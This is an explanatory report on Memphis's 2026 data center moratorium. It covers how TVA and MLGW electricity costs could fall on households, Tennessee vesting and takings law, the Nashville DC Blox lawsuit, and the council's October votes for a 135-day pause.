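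High demand can also raise fuel costs for everyone. TVA may have to run costlier plants or buy power from other suppliers, and it passes changes in those costs on through a monthly fuel charge. Tupelo Water & Light's *Residential Electric Rates* (2026), from a Mississippi city that also buys TVA power, lists a fuel charge of 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, nearly a quarter of the 11.1 cents households paid in total.

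But a large customer can also lower other people's bills. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that rates should fall when a utility's sales grow faster than its costs. He warns that some utilities combine old sales figures with new cost estimates to keep rates high. In its Mississippi report, *In the Dark*, Synapse Energy Economics accepts that data centers can spread fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours but says they may still raise rates for existing customers. The effect on rates depends on what the utility has to build and what the data center pays.

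### An example with numbers

The following figures don't describe any real contract. Suppose a 200-megawatt data center joins a utility that has 400,000 other customers. To serve it, the utility spends $40 million on a substation and line and $400 million on power plants. Loan payments and upkeep cost 10 percent of the combined $440 million each year, or $44 million.

If the utility charges the data center the same rate as a factory, the data center might pay $36 million a year beyond the cost of fuel. The other customers would have to cover the remaining $8 million, or $20 each. If the data center paid $50 million, the other customers would save $15 each, which is the outcome Burgess has in mind.

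The utility has several ways to close the gap. It could put data centers in a separate rate class and charge them the full $44 million. It could require the company to pay for the substation and line upfront. It could also require the data center to use less power at peak times, which utilities call curtailment. If the company agreed to use 40 megawatts less at those times, the utility could build a fifth less generating capacity and save $8 million a year.

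A minimum bill protects against a different risk, that the data center will close or use much less power than it asked for. The company pays for a set share of its contracted power even if it uses less. The last two rows of the table assume that the data center was paying the full $44 million before it closed.

| Arrangement | Left for other customers each year | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
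| Same rate as a factory | $8 million | $20 |
| Factory rate, with the substation and line paid for upfront | $4 million | $10 |
| Factory rate, with a 40-megawatt cut at peak | $0 | $0 |
| Separate rate covering the full cost | $0 | $0 |
| Data center closes, no minimum bill | $44 million | $110 |
| Data center closes, 85 percent minimum bill | $6.6 million | $16.50 |

Dorsey & Whitney's *August 2026 Energy Law Month in Review* (2026) describes a minimum demand charge for transmission in Virginia, based on 85 percent of a large customer's contracted load. Dominion, a Virginia utility, proposed 14-year contracts for customers over 25 megawatts, according to Energy Central's *Dominion proposes higher utility rates, new rate class for data centers*. Contract length matters because a minimum bill ends when the contract does.

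TVA would spread the cost of new power plants over its whole region of about 10 million people, so one data center would add less to each Memphis household's bill than in the example. But Memphians would also share the cost of serving data centers elsewhere in the region.

### What TVA charges

A household pays MLGW mainly for the kilowatt-hours it uses. A large business also pays a demand charge, based on the most power it draws at any one time. BrightRidge, another utility that resells TVA power, lists both kinds of charge for its larger business customers in its *Statement of Amounts* (2026).

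TVA used to bill data centers as manufacturers. On August 20, 2026, two days after the moratorium's first reading, its board met in Memphis and gave them a separate rate. TVA expects them to pay about 10 percent more on average, and those using more than 5 megawatts will also pay a "capacity commitment charge," the Nashville Scene reported. The new rate has four classes, based on how much power a customer contracts for, and TVA planned to phase it in over three fiscal years starting October 1, according to Alabama Daily News' *TVA to raise data centers' electricity rates*. It applies to both existing and new data centers.

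xAI paid MLGW more than $50 million for electricity in 2025, an average of $4.5 million a month, as Hardiman (2026), in *From partial records to massive bills*, found from copies of the bills. A 10 percent increase on that amount would be a little over $5 million a year, which the company could easily afford. It's harder to tell whether it would cover the cost of serving the data center.

Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *TVA's Data Center Rate* (2026) complains that the public saw only one slide about the rate before the board approved it unanimously. The slide did not define a data center, give a minimum contract or exit fee, or explain how TVA calculated its costs. The group asks what would happen if TVA built equipment to last 50 years and the data center closed after five. The capacity commitment charge might help in that case, but outsiders can't tell until TVA publishes its terms.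 The Daily Memphian's *What we do and don't know about TVA's data center rate hikes* also reported that the board had withheld important information.

TVA plans to spend more than $13 billion through fiscal year 2029, according to a TVA press release (2026). The alliance attributes this spending to growing demand, mostly from data centers, but the total includes more than $1 billion a year to maintain and strengthen existing plants and lines. Even so, $13 billion is a lot to recover from customers. Data centers already made up 18 percent of TVA's industrial load in 2025, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026).

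Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a review of nearly 50 state regulatory proceedings, gives reason to want the missing documents. It casts doubt on utilities' claims that other customers would not pay data center costs. The comparison with Memphis is imperfect because TVA and MLGW are publicly owned and have no shareholders to profit from a bad deal. But TVA's customers lack the independent check that state regulators provide elsewhere.

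### SpaceXAI's load and the city's peak

When xAI arrived, the Memphis television station WREG reported that MLGW's demand normally peaks at about 3,000 megawatts in summer and 2,000 in winter. The record is 3,533 megawatts, set in 2007. xAI's first request, for 150 megawatts, was 5 percent of the normal summer peak. In February 2026, TVA's board authorized up to 150 megawatts more through MLGW, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. That probably brings xAI's total to about 300 megawatts, or 10 percent of the normal summer peak.

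Adding 300 megawatts to a normal summer peak still leaves demand on MLGW below its 2007 record, which makes the utility's assurances about local reliability believable. But SpaceXAI's whole computing load was roughly 1,290 megawatts in mid-2026, or 43 percent of the normal summer peak. If MLGW had to supply all of it on top of that peak, demand would be about a fifth above the record.

Colossus 2 gets much of its power from xAI's own turbines rather than from MLGW, but xAI could ask for more grid power later. Hardiman (2025), in *XAI's second data center could use enough electricity to power 40%*, reported that MLGW had discussed supplying up to 1.1 gigawatts at Tulane Road, though MLGW said at the time that it wasn't formally studying the idea.

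### What MLGW said about xAI and its rates

In a fact sheet, MLGW (2024) said it could not legally refuse service that a customer could reasonably demand and the utility could reasonably supply. It could set conditions for new connections, but they had to be fair to all customers. If MLGW discriminated, TVA could cancel its contract and stop supplying the city.

MLGW studied its local network and found that it needed to upgrade one transmission line before xAI could draw 150 megawatts. After the upgrade, MLGW said, xAI's demand would not affect existing customers on its distribution system. Whether TVA had enough power was a separate question. MLGW expected xAI to join TVA's demand response program, in which customers use less power when supply is tight.

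The Southern Environmental Law Center was more worried about the cost. While TVA was considering xAI's request, the center wrote to TVA's directors that ordinary customers would be "subsidizing millions of dollars in infrastructure investments," partly through credits on xAI's bills. MLGW replied that it had treated xAI like similar customers, according to DCD's *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee*. Both could be right, because if a utility normally helps large customers pay for new equipment, it can treat xAI like the others and still charge households for part of the work.

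In January 2026, MLGW raised rates by 4 percent, or about $5 a month for an average household. MLGW (2025) said the money would replace aging equipment, strengthen the grid and upgrade customer service technology. This was the last part of a 12 percent increase that the council approved in 2023, the year before xAI came to Memphis, so its data center can't have been the reason for the plan.

In October MLGW proposed further increases for gas and water. Its chief executive, Doug McGowen, said none of them was related to higher operating costs from data centers, according to the Daily Memphian's *MLGW proposes gas and water rate hikes for 2027 and beyond*. Later that month, Cardozo (2026) reported in *MLGW aprueba aumentos en los servicios públicos de Memphis* that the utility had approved three years of increases, which customers could start paying in January 2027. Customers can learn little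 about their electricity bills from McGowen's statement, since a gas and water increase wouldn't include the cost of TVA's new power plants.

September bills were high because customers used more electricity. The Daily Memphian's *Why your September MLGW bill was so high* reported that, according to MLGW, its customers had used 31 percent more during a heat dome. Data centers could still raise bills in the future, but there is no good evidence that SpaceXAI caused MLGW's own 2026 increase.

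### What Spinosa's plan could add to state law

Tennessee had already passed a law on part of the problem. The amended text of the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1847* (2026) generally bars cities and utilities from paying for the lines, substations and other equipment needed to serve a data center whose peak demand is expected to reach 50 megawatts or more in its first three years.

Senator Brent Taylor, the Memphis Republican who sponsored the law, said that "under no circumstances should ratepayers have to pay" for these improvements, according to WKRN's *New Tennessee law requires data centers to pay*. But the law allows exceptions. News From The States' *Lee signs Trump data center cost protection pledge* reported that utilities can share the cost if an upgrade benefits other customers or follows the normal rules for large customers. The exceptions in the amended text are narrower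 than this summary suggests. To treat the cost as a general improvement, a utility must meet all four conditions, one of which limits the exception to repairing, maintaining or replacing equipment that somebody else originally paid for. A utility can reimburse a data center under its standard policies only if existing customers' rates don't go up.

The law has larger gaps. It covers wires and substations but not power plants, and TVA's terms override it where they conflict. The original bill would have barred utilities from raising other customers' rates because of a data center's demand, but an amendment removed that ban. The law doesn't apply to xAI's 2024 contracts unless someone amends or renews them. Because the threshold applies to each building, a developer might avoid it by putting up three 45-megawatt buildings instead of one large one.

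Spinosa's framework could close that last gap with a local rule that counted the whole site. It could also require a developer to show the council its agreement with MLGW before building, including who pays for the substation and how much power the company will give up at peak times. A charge only for data centers would be risky, given MLGW's warning about discrimination. It would be safer to set the same terms for every very large customer, or to press TVA to strengthen its own rate.

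### The replies to the two plans

Amber Sherman called the committee meeting a "mess" and objected that residents had asked for a moratorium. Her objection was partly about timing. According to Word in Black, Spinosa's plan would not "stop the clock" on new projects or keep companies from building elsewhere in Memphis.

Yolanda Cooper-Sutton complained that the plans ignored the placement of data centers in Black neighborhoods. In July she had told colleagues they needed to be "really aggressive" about guardrails. The Flyer doesn't report who kept her from moving forward with the rules she was writing with county commissioner Erika Sugarmon, or why.

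Stopping that effort seems like a mistake, whatever the reason, because a draft with a commissioner's support would have had an advantage once it reached the county commission.

Allan Wade, the council's attorney, thought the council could pursue both the moratorium and the framework. He said a moratorium would give the council time to develop a framework like Spinosa's, and that Spinosa's work could "move the ball down the road faster than a year," after which the city would no longer need the moratorium.

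### Whether the plans were rivals to the pause

The two plans consisted mostly of rules the moratorium was supposed to produce. Spinosa's framework covered much of what the moratorium's sponsors had asked for. Warren added disclosure requirements and penalties, which would have made other rules easier to enforce.

The two members' plans conflicted with a moratorium only if the council adopted them instead of one. Spinosa's principles could not stop a project while staff turned them into an ordinance. Until the new rules took effect, a company could apply under the old ones and might later argue that it had a right to finish its project.

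Supporters of the plans could reasonably say that a year was too long. Olive Branch, a Mississippi suburb of Memphis, began discussing data center rules in June 2026 and adopted them on August 18, the day of the Memphis ordinance's first reading. The new rules limit noise and how close data centers can be to homes, according to the Daily Memphian's *Olive Branch restricts data centers* (2026). Memphis would probably need longer, because it shares its zoning code with the county and wanted to regulate more subjects.

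The best choice in September was to combine them, as Nashville had done, with a pause that lasted until the new rules took effect. Under Wade's approach, though, weak rules could end the pause as easily as strong ones. The council could have guarded against that by listing in the moratorium ordinance what the rules had to cover, including where companies could build, before the pause could end early.

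## Whether the city could lawfully stop issuing permits

Councilwoman Janika White asked on August 18 whether a moratorium could expose Memphis to lawsuits. On September 1, the council's attorney, Allan Wade, warned that "You can't continue a moratorium indefinitely," the Memphis Flyer reported. The ordinance had a one-year limit, and Wade cited no law in the remarks the paper quoted.

A developer sued Nashville three weeks after that city adopted a pause, so the answer to White's question is yes. Memphis could probably have successfully defended a one-year pause against a developer who owned industrial land but had not applied for a permit. It would have had more trouble against one who had already applied, because Tennessee strengthened those developers' rights in 2025.

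### Whether a pause is a zoning change

Tennessee cities get their zoning power from the state, which also sets the procedure for using it. Before a council amends its zoning, it generally has to submit the change to a planning body for review and hold a public hearing with advance notice. If the moratorium counted as an amendment and the council skipped those steps, a developer could ask a court to strike it down for that reason alone.

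The state supreme court distinguished legislative from administrative zoning decisions in *McCallen v. City of Memphis* (1990), according to a University of Tennessee policy guide (2026). Changing the text of a zoning ordinance is legislative, and courts give councils wide discretion over it. Reviewing a site plan or building permit is administrative, so officials have much less discretion to refuse approval.

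The moratorium was partly legislative, because the council would have passed it as an ordinance, and partly administrative, because it would have stopped staff from issuing permits. A developer could argue that it suspended by-right uses and therefore amended the zoning code. The city could reply that the code would not change and that the land would have the same zoning after the pause.

Cities seem to have the power under state law to impose a moratorium. MTAS's *Development Moratorium*, from a University of Tennessee service that advises cities, explains that when a city "enacts a moratorium on development or construction," a developer's protected period stops running until the moratorium ends. The legislature probably wouldn't have written that rule if it thought cities lacked this power. The rule doesn't settle which procedure a city must follow, however, so the safest course for Memphis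 was to send the ordinance to the Land Use Control Board and hold a hearing, as it would for a zoning amendment.

### Which projects keep the old rules

A developer with a vested right can build under the rules in force on an earlier date, even if the city has since changed them. Tennessee courts used to make that right hard to get. *Vested Property Rights* (2025) describes a case in which the state Court of Appeals required a building permit plus substantial construction or spending. The developer hadn't met that requirement for the seventh phase of its project, so it had to follow newer road standards.

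The legislature passed a more generous law in 2014 and amended it in 2025. According to O'Hara's *Defining “Substantial Compliance” for the Purposes of Tennessee Code Annotated § 13-3-413* (2025), the right now begins when a developer submits a development plan, not when the city approves it. Submitting a building permit application that substantially complies with local rules has the same effect. Protection from a permit application lasts three years, and the change took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1313* (2025).

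SpaceXAI applied to build Minihard in March 2026, after the change. If its application was in order, the company could probably rely on the rules in force when it applied until March 2029, whatever the council did. A moratorium might still have delayed the work, since there would be no reason to pause the vested-rights period during a moratorium if a moratorium couldn't delay projects with those rights.

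Large projects built in phases can get longer protection. According to MTAS's summary of the rules, a developer can keep the standards that applied to the first phase for up to 15 years if it maintains its permits. This right passes to whoever buys the land. An approved plan for several buildings beside Colossus 2 could therefore have protected a fifth SpaceXAI data center from new rules, but the March 2026 application was for a single building.

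An owner who has not applied for anything has no such protection, even if the zoning is favorable. In *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al*, Judge Usman concluded that a trial court had misapplied the 2014 law when it found that two new zoning ordinances had given developers vested rights. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has recommended that Tennessee protect the zoning in force when someone buys a property, which suggests that buyers don't already have that protection.

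The word "accepting" in the Memphis ordinance is important because submitting an application now creates the right. The city would probably have prevented new rights by refusing to accept applications.

But it could do that only once the ordinance took effect. Nine weeks passed between the first reading on August 18 and the votes on October 20, and a developer who submitted a complete application in that time could have claimed three years under the old rules. The 2025 law therefore gives developers a reason to file as soon as a council begins to discuss a pause, and Memphis's three readings gave them time to do so.

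### Whether the city would owe landowners money

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule that restricts how owners use their land may count as a taking even if they keep the land.

The main Supreme Court case on temporary building bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while the agency wrote a plan to protect the lake. They argued that any complete ban on building, however short, was automatically a taking. The court rejected that argument 6–3 and told judges to weigh, in each case, how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what the government was doing. The majority thought an automatic rule would lead planners to rush their work. It also wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve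 "special skepticism."

A developer that owned industrial land in Memphis but had not filed an application would have had a weak claim under that test. During the one-year pause, it could still have built a warehouse or a factory, or sold the land to someone who wanted to build one. The Tahoe owners lost even though they could build nothing for almost three years. The Memphis developer would have had a better case if it had recently paid a high price for the land because the zoning allowed a data center, or if the council had kept renewing the pause. Wade's warning fits the law well on renewals.

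Four days before the first vote in Memphis, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee ruled on how soon a landowner can sue. The owner in that case had bought a derelict building in Nashville, on land zoned to allow apartments by right, and applied in June 2022 to redevelop it. The planning commission put an indefinite hold on the application because the city might need some of the land for a road. The owner said the hold was costing about $200,000 a month, which would total around $10 million by the time of the ruling.

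In *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville*, a lower court had thrown out the owner's suit because Nashville had never formally decided on the application. Judge Hermandorfer (2026) wrote that Nashville's hold on the application was itself a final decision, so the owner could sue. The appeals court did not decide whether the hold was a taking, and noted earlier rulings that a delay must be "extraordinary" to count as one.

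The Memphis ordinance was much easier to defend than that hold because it had an end date, applied to every new data center, and was meant to give the council time to write zoning rules. But the ruling suggests that a developer could have sued before the pause ended.

A lawsuit can also end a moratorium without a court ruling. Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The commissioners replaced it with a checklist for developers, which the county's top official thought was easier to defend legally. Memphis was in a stronger position because Texas counties generally lack the zoning powers of a Tennessee city. Still, some council members might have found a $100 million claim hard to ignore, since it is about 30 times what Memphis planned to spend near Colossus 1 from a year of the site's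 taxes.

### The DC Blox case in Nashville

DC Blox, an Atlanta company, wants to build a data center costing more than $700 million beside the Nashville Zoo. It filed for a building permit in early summer 2026, before the city changed its rules. Nashville's public radio station, WPLN (2026), warned in July that the 2025 vesting law might put the project beyond the council's control.

On July 21 the council unanimously paused all data center permits until December 1 and adopted permanent rules at the same meeting, the Nashville Scene reported. DC Blox bought the site that month for $23 million. The council then agreed to take the land by eminent domain, the government's power to buy property from an unwilling owner for a public purpose.

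DC Blox sued Nashville's Metro government in federal court on August 11. According to Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*, the company called the pause a "targeted attack" and said the city had illegally changed the rules after the company had the permits it needed. It also claimed that the city had violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against treating similar people differently without a good enough reason. The city's zoning administrator had found the project acceptable under the earlier zoning, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026).

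Judge Eli Richardson dismissed the suit in early October, partly because DC Blox was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The company had first applied before it owned the land, so it mattered which right it thought the city had violated. Richardson also refused to block the moratorium while the case continued and gave the company 21 days to explain itself better, according to *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026). Byrom counts only three of the nine claims as dismissed, which is hard to reconcile with Akers's statement in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* that the court had "largely dismissed" the case.

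The dismissal was without prejudice, so DC Blox could try again, and it said it would amend its complaint. Richardson's reasons concerned how the company wrote its complaint more than whether a city may pause data centers, so the ruling gave little support to a Memphis moratorium. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) reported that a federal judge would hear arguments on December 1, the day the pause expired.

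DC Blox lost again two days later, when Nashville's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that the company could not build under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). The new rules do not allow a data center on the site.

The zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, had reluctantly sided with DC Blox. Nashville's old code had no category for data centers, so he first classified the project as an office and then, after receiving floor plans on July 17, as a warehouse. The zoning allowed both. Hargis said he loved the new ordinance but that "you can't change the rules midstream." Courtney Johnston, a council member who challenged his decision, said that by his reasoning a developer "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and call it a site plan.

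The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026) reports the arguments at the hearing. Bill Herbert, representing the zoo, said that a developer needs an issued building permit to have a vested right and that DC Blox had none. He added that the city had rejected the company's site plan in June and that the rejection still stood when the new rules took effect. DC Blox's lawyer, Doug Sloan, replied that the company had vested "in a use" and did not need a permit. The board's chair called the state law "weirdly written" but sided with the zoo.

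Herbert's point about the permit seems to conflict with the 2025 amendment, which protects an application starting the day a developer submits it. The rejected site plan is a better argument, because an application must substantially comply with local rules. DC Blox could appeal to the county's chancery court but had not decided whether to. If it does, the court may have to decide how complete an application must be, which would matter to every Tennessee city considering a pause.

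A Memphis landowner who hadn't applied would have a weaker case than DC Blox, which had applied and has still lost so far. SpaceXAI might have tried the equal protection argument, since the council took up the ordinance soon after Musk announced Minihard and members complained openly about the company. But the pause covered the whole industry, and courts usually uphold economic rules if the city had any rational reason for them, which noise, water and power use would probably provide.

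### Other pauses in Tennessee

Knoxville avoided most of this risk by acting early. According to the City of Knoxville, its council approved a one-year pause on July 7, 2026, when no developer had a proposal pending. That left no application that might still fall under the old rules, and made it hard for any developer to claim that the city had singled it out.

Nashville's pause lasted a little over four months. The Memphis Flyer reported that Knox, Warren and Coffee counties had also paused data centers by mid-August, but did not give the lengths. Tennessee Lookout reported pauses of at least a year in two rural areas, which are very likely Warren and Coffee. No court has yet ruled on the merits of any of these pauses.

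### Whether the state could override local rules

The Tennessee General Assembly could make much of this argument irrelevant. The state gives cities their zoning power, so the legislature can also take some of it away, including by canceling rules a city has already adopted. In 2025 it took a milder step by making developers' rights vest earlier, on the day they apply.

In August, State Senator Heidi Campbell, a Nashville Democrat, said she would introduce a bill to guarantee local governments the authority to approve or reject data centers. The Flyer reported that she announced it amid concern that the legislature might restrict local regulation instead. Democrats hold a small minority of the seats, so her bill would need substantial Republican support.

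A moratorium might find some support among Tennessee politicians. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican U.S. senator who was running for governor, opposed the DC Blox project, and the zoo's petition had more than 540,000 signatures by early July. In December, The Nashville Focal listed House Bills 24 and 27 among the proposals before state and Nashville lawmakers to limit data centers. An override is still possible, but a legislator who voted for one would be siding with data center developers against a very popular zoo.

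## The mayor's study and the council's votes in October

On October 20, 2026, the Memphis council adopted a 135-day pause, which is short enough to avoid most of these legal risks. Mayor Paul Young defended the pause the next day. A study he had ordered on October 9 probably helped it pass.

### Young's position before October

Young at first defended xAI. In an interview probably from spring 2025, he told WREG that critics had made many accusations "without being rooted in fact." Environmental groups were saying that xAI planned to install 45 to 90 gas turbines, and Young said he didn't know where those numbers came from. He said the company had cut its turbines from 35 to 21 and would use only 15, for backup power. The groups' range looks too high for Colossus 1, but by May 2026 the company had 46 turbines in Southaven.

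By August 2026 Young wanted regulation, and five days before the first vote on the moratorium he published a commentary calling for new rules for growth. He does not appear to have said that month whether he supported the one-year ordinance, and the planning staff do not appear to have commented on it. Brett Ragsdale, the planning director, and Antonio Adams, the city's chief operating officer, had urged caution at the July 7 committee meeting, which was the closest thing to a staff position.

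### The disorder on October 6

After the second reading on September 1, the council could have held its final vote later that month. On October 6, having already postponed the vote at least once, it voted 7–5 to postpone it again. The moratorium was first on an agenda of more than 30 items, and the council did not reach the others. Police and City Hall security cleared the chamber, according to the Daily Memphian's *Anger erupts at City Hall as data center pause vote pushed*.

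*After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (Gainor, 2026) reported protests, calls to police and a fist fight. TMZ's *Elon Musk Data Center Fight Sparks Chaos at Memphis City Council Meeting* (2026) reported a crowd of more than 100 people and said the fight was between two women in the lobby. It also described an argument in which council member Yolanda Cooper-Sutton accused fellow member JB Smiley Jr. of repeatedly confusing people, and Smiley said the council should have listened to the residents who came.

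The delay also worked against the moratorium's supporters by giving developers two more weeks to file applications under the old rules.

### The mayor's 90-day study

Young signed an executive order on Friday, October 9, three days after the disorder. The order set up a working group to develop data center guidelines within 90 days, according to the Daily Memphian's *Young orders 90-day data center review*. The mayor appoints the experts, and the city's chief operating officer leads the work, Cardozo reported. If Adams still holds that job, the study's leader worried in July about the message the city was sending to developers. Residents who distrust the process will probably notice, though this doesn't mean the recommendations will be weak.

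*Mayor Paul Young Signs Order for 90-Day Data Center Study* (Johnson, 2026) lists six subjects for the study: land use and neighborhood protections, infrastructure, air quality, water and the aquifer, energy and utility costs, and noise. These cover most of what residents had complained about since 2024. The list omits jobs, public notice and nondisclosure agreements, although the sponsors had asked for hiring commitments and Protect Our Aquifer had asked for rules on notice and secrecy.

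The water group had also wanted affected residents to vote alongside the experts. Young's order gives residents no say in the recommendations, but it aims to inform them about how data centers work and what effects they may have. That is more than he offered earlier, when he turned down a request for a public hearing on xAI's water use.

The study covers large-scale data centers, including "hyperscale" ones, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies. If the working group recommends a threshold in megawatts, permanent rules could exclude the small server buildings that the sponsors' definition included.

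The mayor can use an executive order to direct what city staff study, but only the council and the county commission can change the zoning code. The order may still have affected the October 20 vote, because it gave council members who disliked a long moratorium a date by which to expect recommendations.

### The votes on October 20

The council voted on two pauses that night. The longer one failed on a tie, and the 135-day version then passed, West Kentucky Star reported.

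| Date | Question | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | One-year ordinance, first reading | 13 | 0 | Passed |
| October 6 | Put off the final vote until October 20 | 7 | 5 | Passed |
| October 20 | Longer moratorium | 6 | 6 | Failed |
| October 20 | 135-day pause | 7 | 5 | Passed |

One of the 13 members was absent for the tie, according to *Data Centers Are on Your Ballot. Memphis Lost by One Vote* (DemCast USA, Canter and Carter, 2026), a partisan newsletter that does not name the member. One more yes would have passed the longer moratorium, but the absent member might have voted no, and it would have failed 6–7.

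The Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers* covers the members' individual votes. If the same twelve members voted both times, at least one of the seven votes for the 135-day pause came from a member who had just opposed the longer moratorium, since only six had supported it. That member objected to the length or something else in the longer version but was willing to stop new projects for a while, so the tie was not simply between members who wanted a pause and members who didn't. At least one member also voted for both measures, since only six had opposed the longer moratorium.

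The five votes against the 135-day pause are harder to interpret. Some members may have thought it was too short to be worthwhile, while others may have opposed any pause. Depending on how many members voted for both pauses, between seven and twelve of those present voted for at least one.

### The reasons members and residents gave

Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said that land use is "the only thing that we can do," and that industrial zoning was the reason Musk could build in Memphis. Zoning is the council's main tool for stopping a data center on privately owned industrial land, which is why the council was arguing about permits when so many of the complaints were about air and electricity. Logan slightly overstated the council's limits, since it also approves utility rate increases and voted on the sale of land for xAI's wastewater plant.

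Logan's point could support either length of pause. If the zoning let Musk in, the council should change it and needs a pause long enough to do so. A member who expected a quick change could accept 135 days, while one who expected a long negotiation with the county would want more.

It also limits what the council can do with Young's study. The council could put rules on location and noise into the zoning code. Recommendations on turbine exhaust or electricity costs would mostly have to go to the county health department, MLGW and TVA.

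Among the other members, Janika White had earlier expressed concern about lawsuits, Philip Spinosa had said he wanted to regulate sooner, and Jeff Warren had said he feared driving the industry away. None of these views required a vote against the longer moratorium, but each would have made a shorter one more attractive.

Supporters in the audience also described the moratorium as temporary. Johnathan Isom, a cofounder of the community service group Young Minds United, told the council that its purpose was "not to stop progress, but to give our city time." He accepted that data centers might bring jobs and investment, but asked members to consider air, water and electricity too.

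### How long the failed moratorium would have lasted

Accounts differ on how long the defeated measure would have lasted. CBS News and Cardozo call it a one-year moratorium. West Kentucky Star and Gainor and Reiss say 18 months. The Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* calls it "indefinite."

The proposed moratorium's length most likely changed from one year to 18 months during the October 20 meeting. TMZ was still describing a one-year moratorium on October 7, and on the morning of the vote Gainor described a pause of "up to a year." That night, Gainor and Reiss gave the length as 18 months. Gainor is unlikely to have changed the figure by accident after just writing about the one-year plan, so 18 months is probably right for the version that failed. The outlets that said one year may have repeated the figure used since August.

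It is unclear who proposed the extra six months, or why. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy had called for 18-month moratoriums across the Southeast on the day of the first reading, but the council could have chosen that length independently. "Indefinite" is the hardest description to explain. It may mean that the pause would have lasted until new rules took effect, for up to 18 months.

An 18-month pause starting in October 2026 would have ended in April 2028. After *Tahoe-Sierra*, a pause of more than a year is harder to defend in court, so a member who was comfortable with one year could reasonably have voted against 18 months. If the sponsors lengthened the measure that night, that change may have lost them the vote they needed.

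### How a 13–0 vote became a tie

At least six members who voted yes in August voted no in October. The first reading was an easy vote because members could still vote no later. Hardiman reported that some members had begun to push back by the second reading on September 1. The Greater Memphis Chamber opposed the moratorium from the start, so its opposition alone can't explain the change.

By October, members had an alternative that they had lacked in August. Spinosa and Warren had offered their plans, Wade had suggested that the rules might take less than a year, and the mayor had promised recommendations within 90 days. A member could now oppose the longer moratorium and still claim to be regulating data centers. The council passed a shorter pause minutes or hours later, which suggests that having this option mattered more than any general change in members' views of the industry.

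The sponsors might reply that nothing had changed in the neighborhoods. SpaceXAI was still expanding, the by-right process was still in place, and a mayor's study would produce only advice. That criticism is fair against members who opposed any pause, but weaker against those who voted for a 135-day pause, since they did stop the city from taking new applications during the study.

### What the 135-day pause covers

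The pause stops new data center applications through March 5, 2027. Cardozo describes it as an amendment, which suggests that the council kept the ordinance it had been considering and shortened the period. If so, the rest of the August text may still apply, including its broad definition of a data center and its freeze on every stage of a permit. West Kentucky Star describes the pause as halting approvals, which would fit that wider freeze. If the pause stops only new applications, staff could keep working on those already filed.

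Colossus 2 is exempt because the city has already approved its permits. The exemption probably also covers Minihard, which appears to be part of the same complex. So the pause most likely doesn't affect any building SpaceXAI had under construction in Memphis in October.

Young defended the pause on October 21. He said the city needed to stop approving projects until it had rules, whether that took 135 days or a year. He acknowledged that some residents were frustrated and said the city could extend the pause if necessary.

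Young's aim of having rules in place before the next application is a better argument for extending the pause automatically than for ending it after 135 days. Unless the council acts, developers can apply again on March 6 under whatever rules exist then.

Letting the pause end before the rules take effect would be risky. A developer with an empty factory and a permit in early March could have a data center running in July if the work took 122 days, as it did for Colossus 1.

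### Whether the city can write rules by March 5

Ninety days from October 9 is January 7, 2027. That leaves 57 days until the pause ends. In that time the city would have to turn the recommendations into an ordinance, send it to the Land Use Control Board, hold a public hearing and take three votes.

The council's 2026 meetings on data centers fell on the first and third Tuesdays of the month. If it keeps to that schedule and calls no extra meetings, the latest possible timetable looks like this:

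| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 7, 2027 | The 90-day study ends |
| February 2 | Last date for the first reading |
| February 16 | Second reading |
| March 2 | Third reading |
| March 5 | The pause ends |

This timetable allows 26 days between the end of the study and the first reading. Even if the planning board can review the draft between readings, there is almost no room for delay. The moratorium took 63 days from its first reading to its final vote, although it was much simpler than a set of zoning rules.

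The county commission also has to approve the rules, because Dries reported that the city meant to put them in the joint code. Under the timetable above, the commission would have three days to act after the council's last vote. The 2012 amendments took about half a year just to reach that point.

The council's tentative zoning ordinance has already passed the first of three votes. If members can add the study's recommendations to it, they would need only two more readings, on February 16 and March 2. That would give them 40 days after the study instead of 26. They could also begin drafting before the study ends, especially on noise and distance, using other cities' rules as models. But a major change late in the process might require another review by the planning board.

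An extension therefore looks likely if the city wants thorough rules. The council could add 230 days and keep the total to a year, which would be easier to defend in court than the 18-month version. But if an extension needs its own ordinance, it would have to pass three readings, the first by February 2. In that case, members would have less than four weeks after receiving the study to decide whether they needed more time.

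By early December the working group was nearly two-thirds of the way through its 90 days and did not appear to have published any recommendations.

### The county's framework and its own possible pause

In late November, Shelby County's commissioners were preparing to vote on a framework for regulating where data centers can go. A separate ordinance could stop permits for new data centers for up to a year, according to the Daily Memphian's *County Commission follows familiar path on regulating data centers*. The council had debated the same combination of siting rules and a permit pause since September.

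The framework could help meet the March deadline. Commissioner Erika Sugarmon had been working on rules with Cooper-Sutton, so the county had probably already done some of the work. If the council and the commission work from the same draft, the county's approval might take weeks instead of months. If each adopts its own framework first, they will have to settle the differences before they can amend the joint code.

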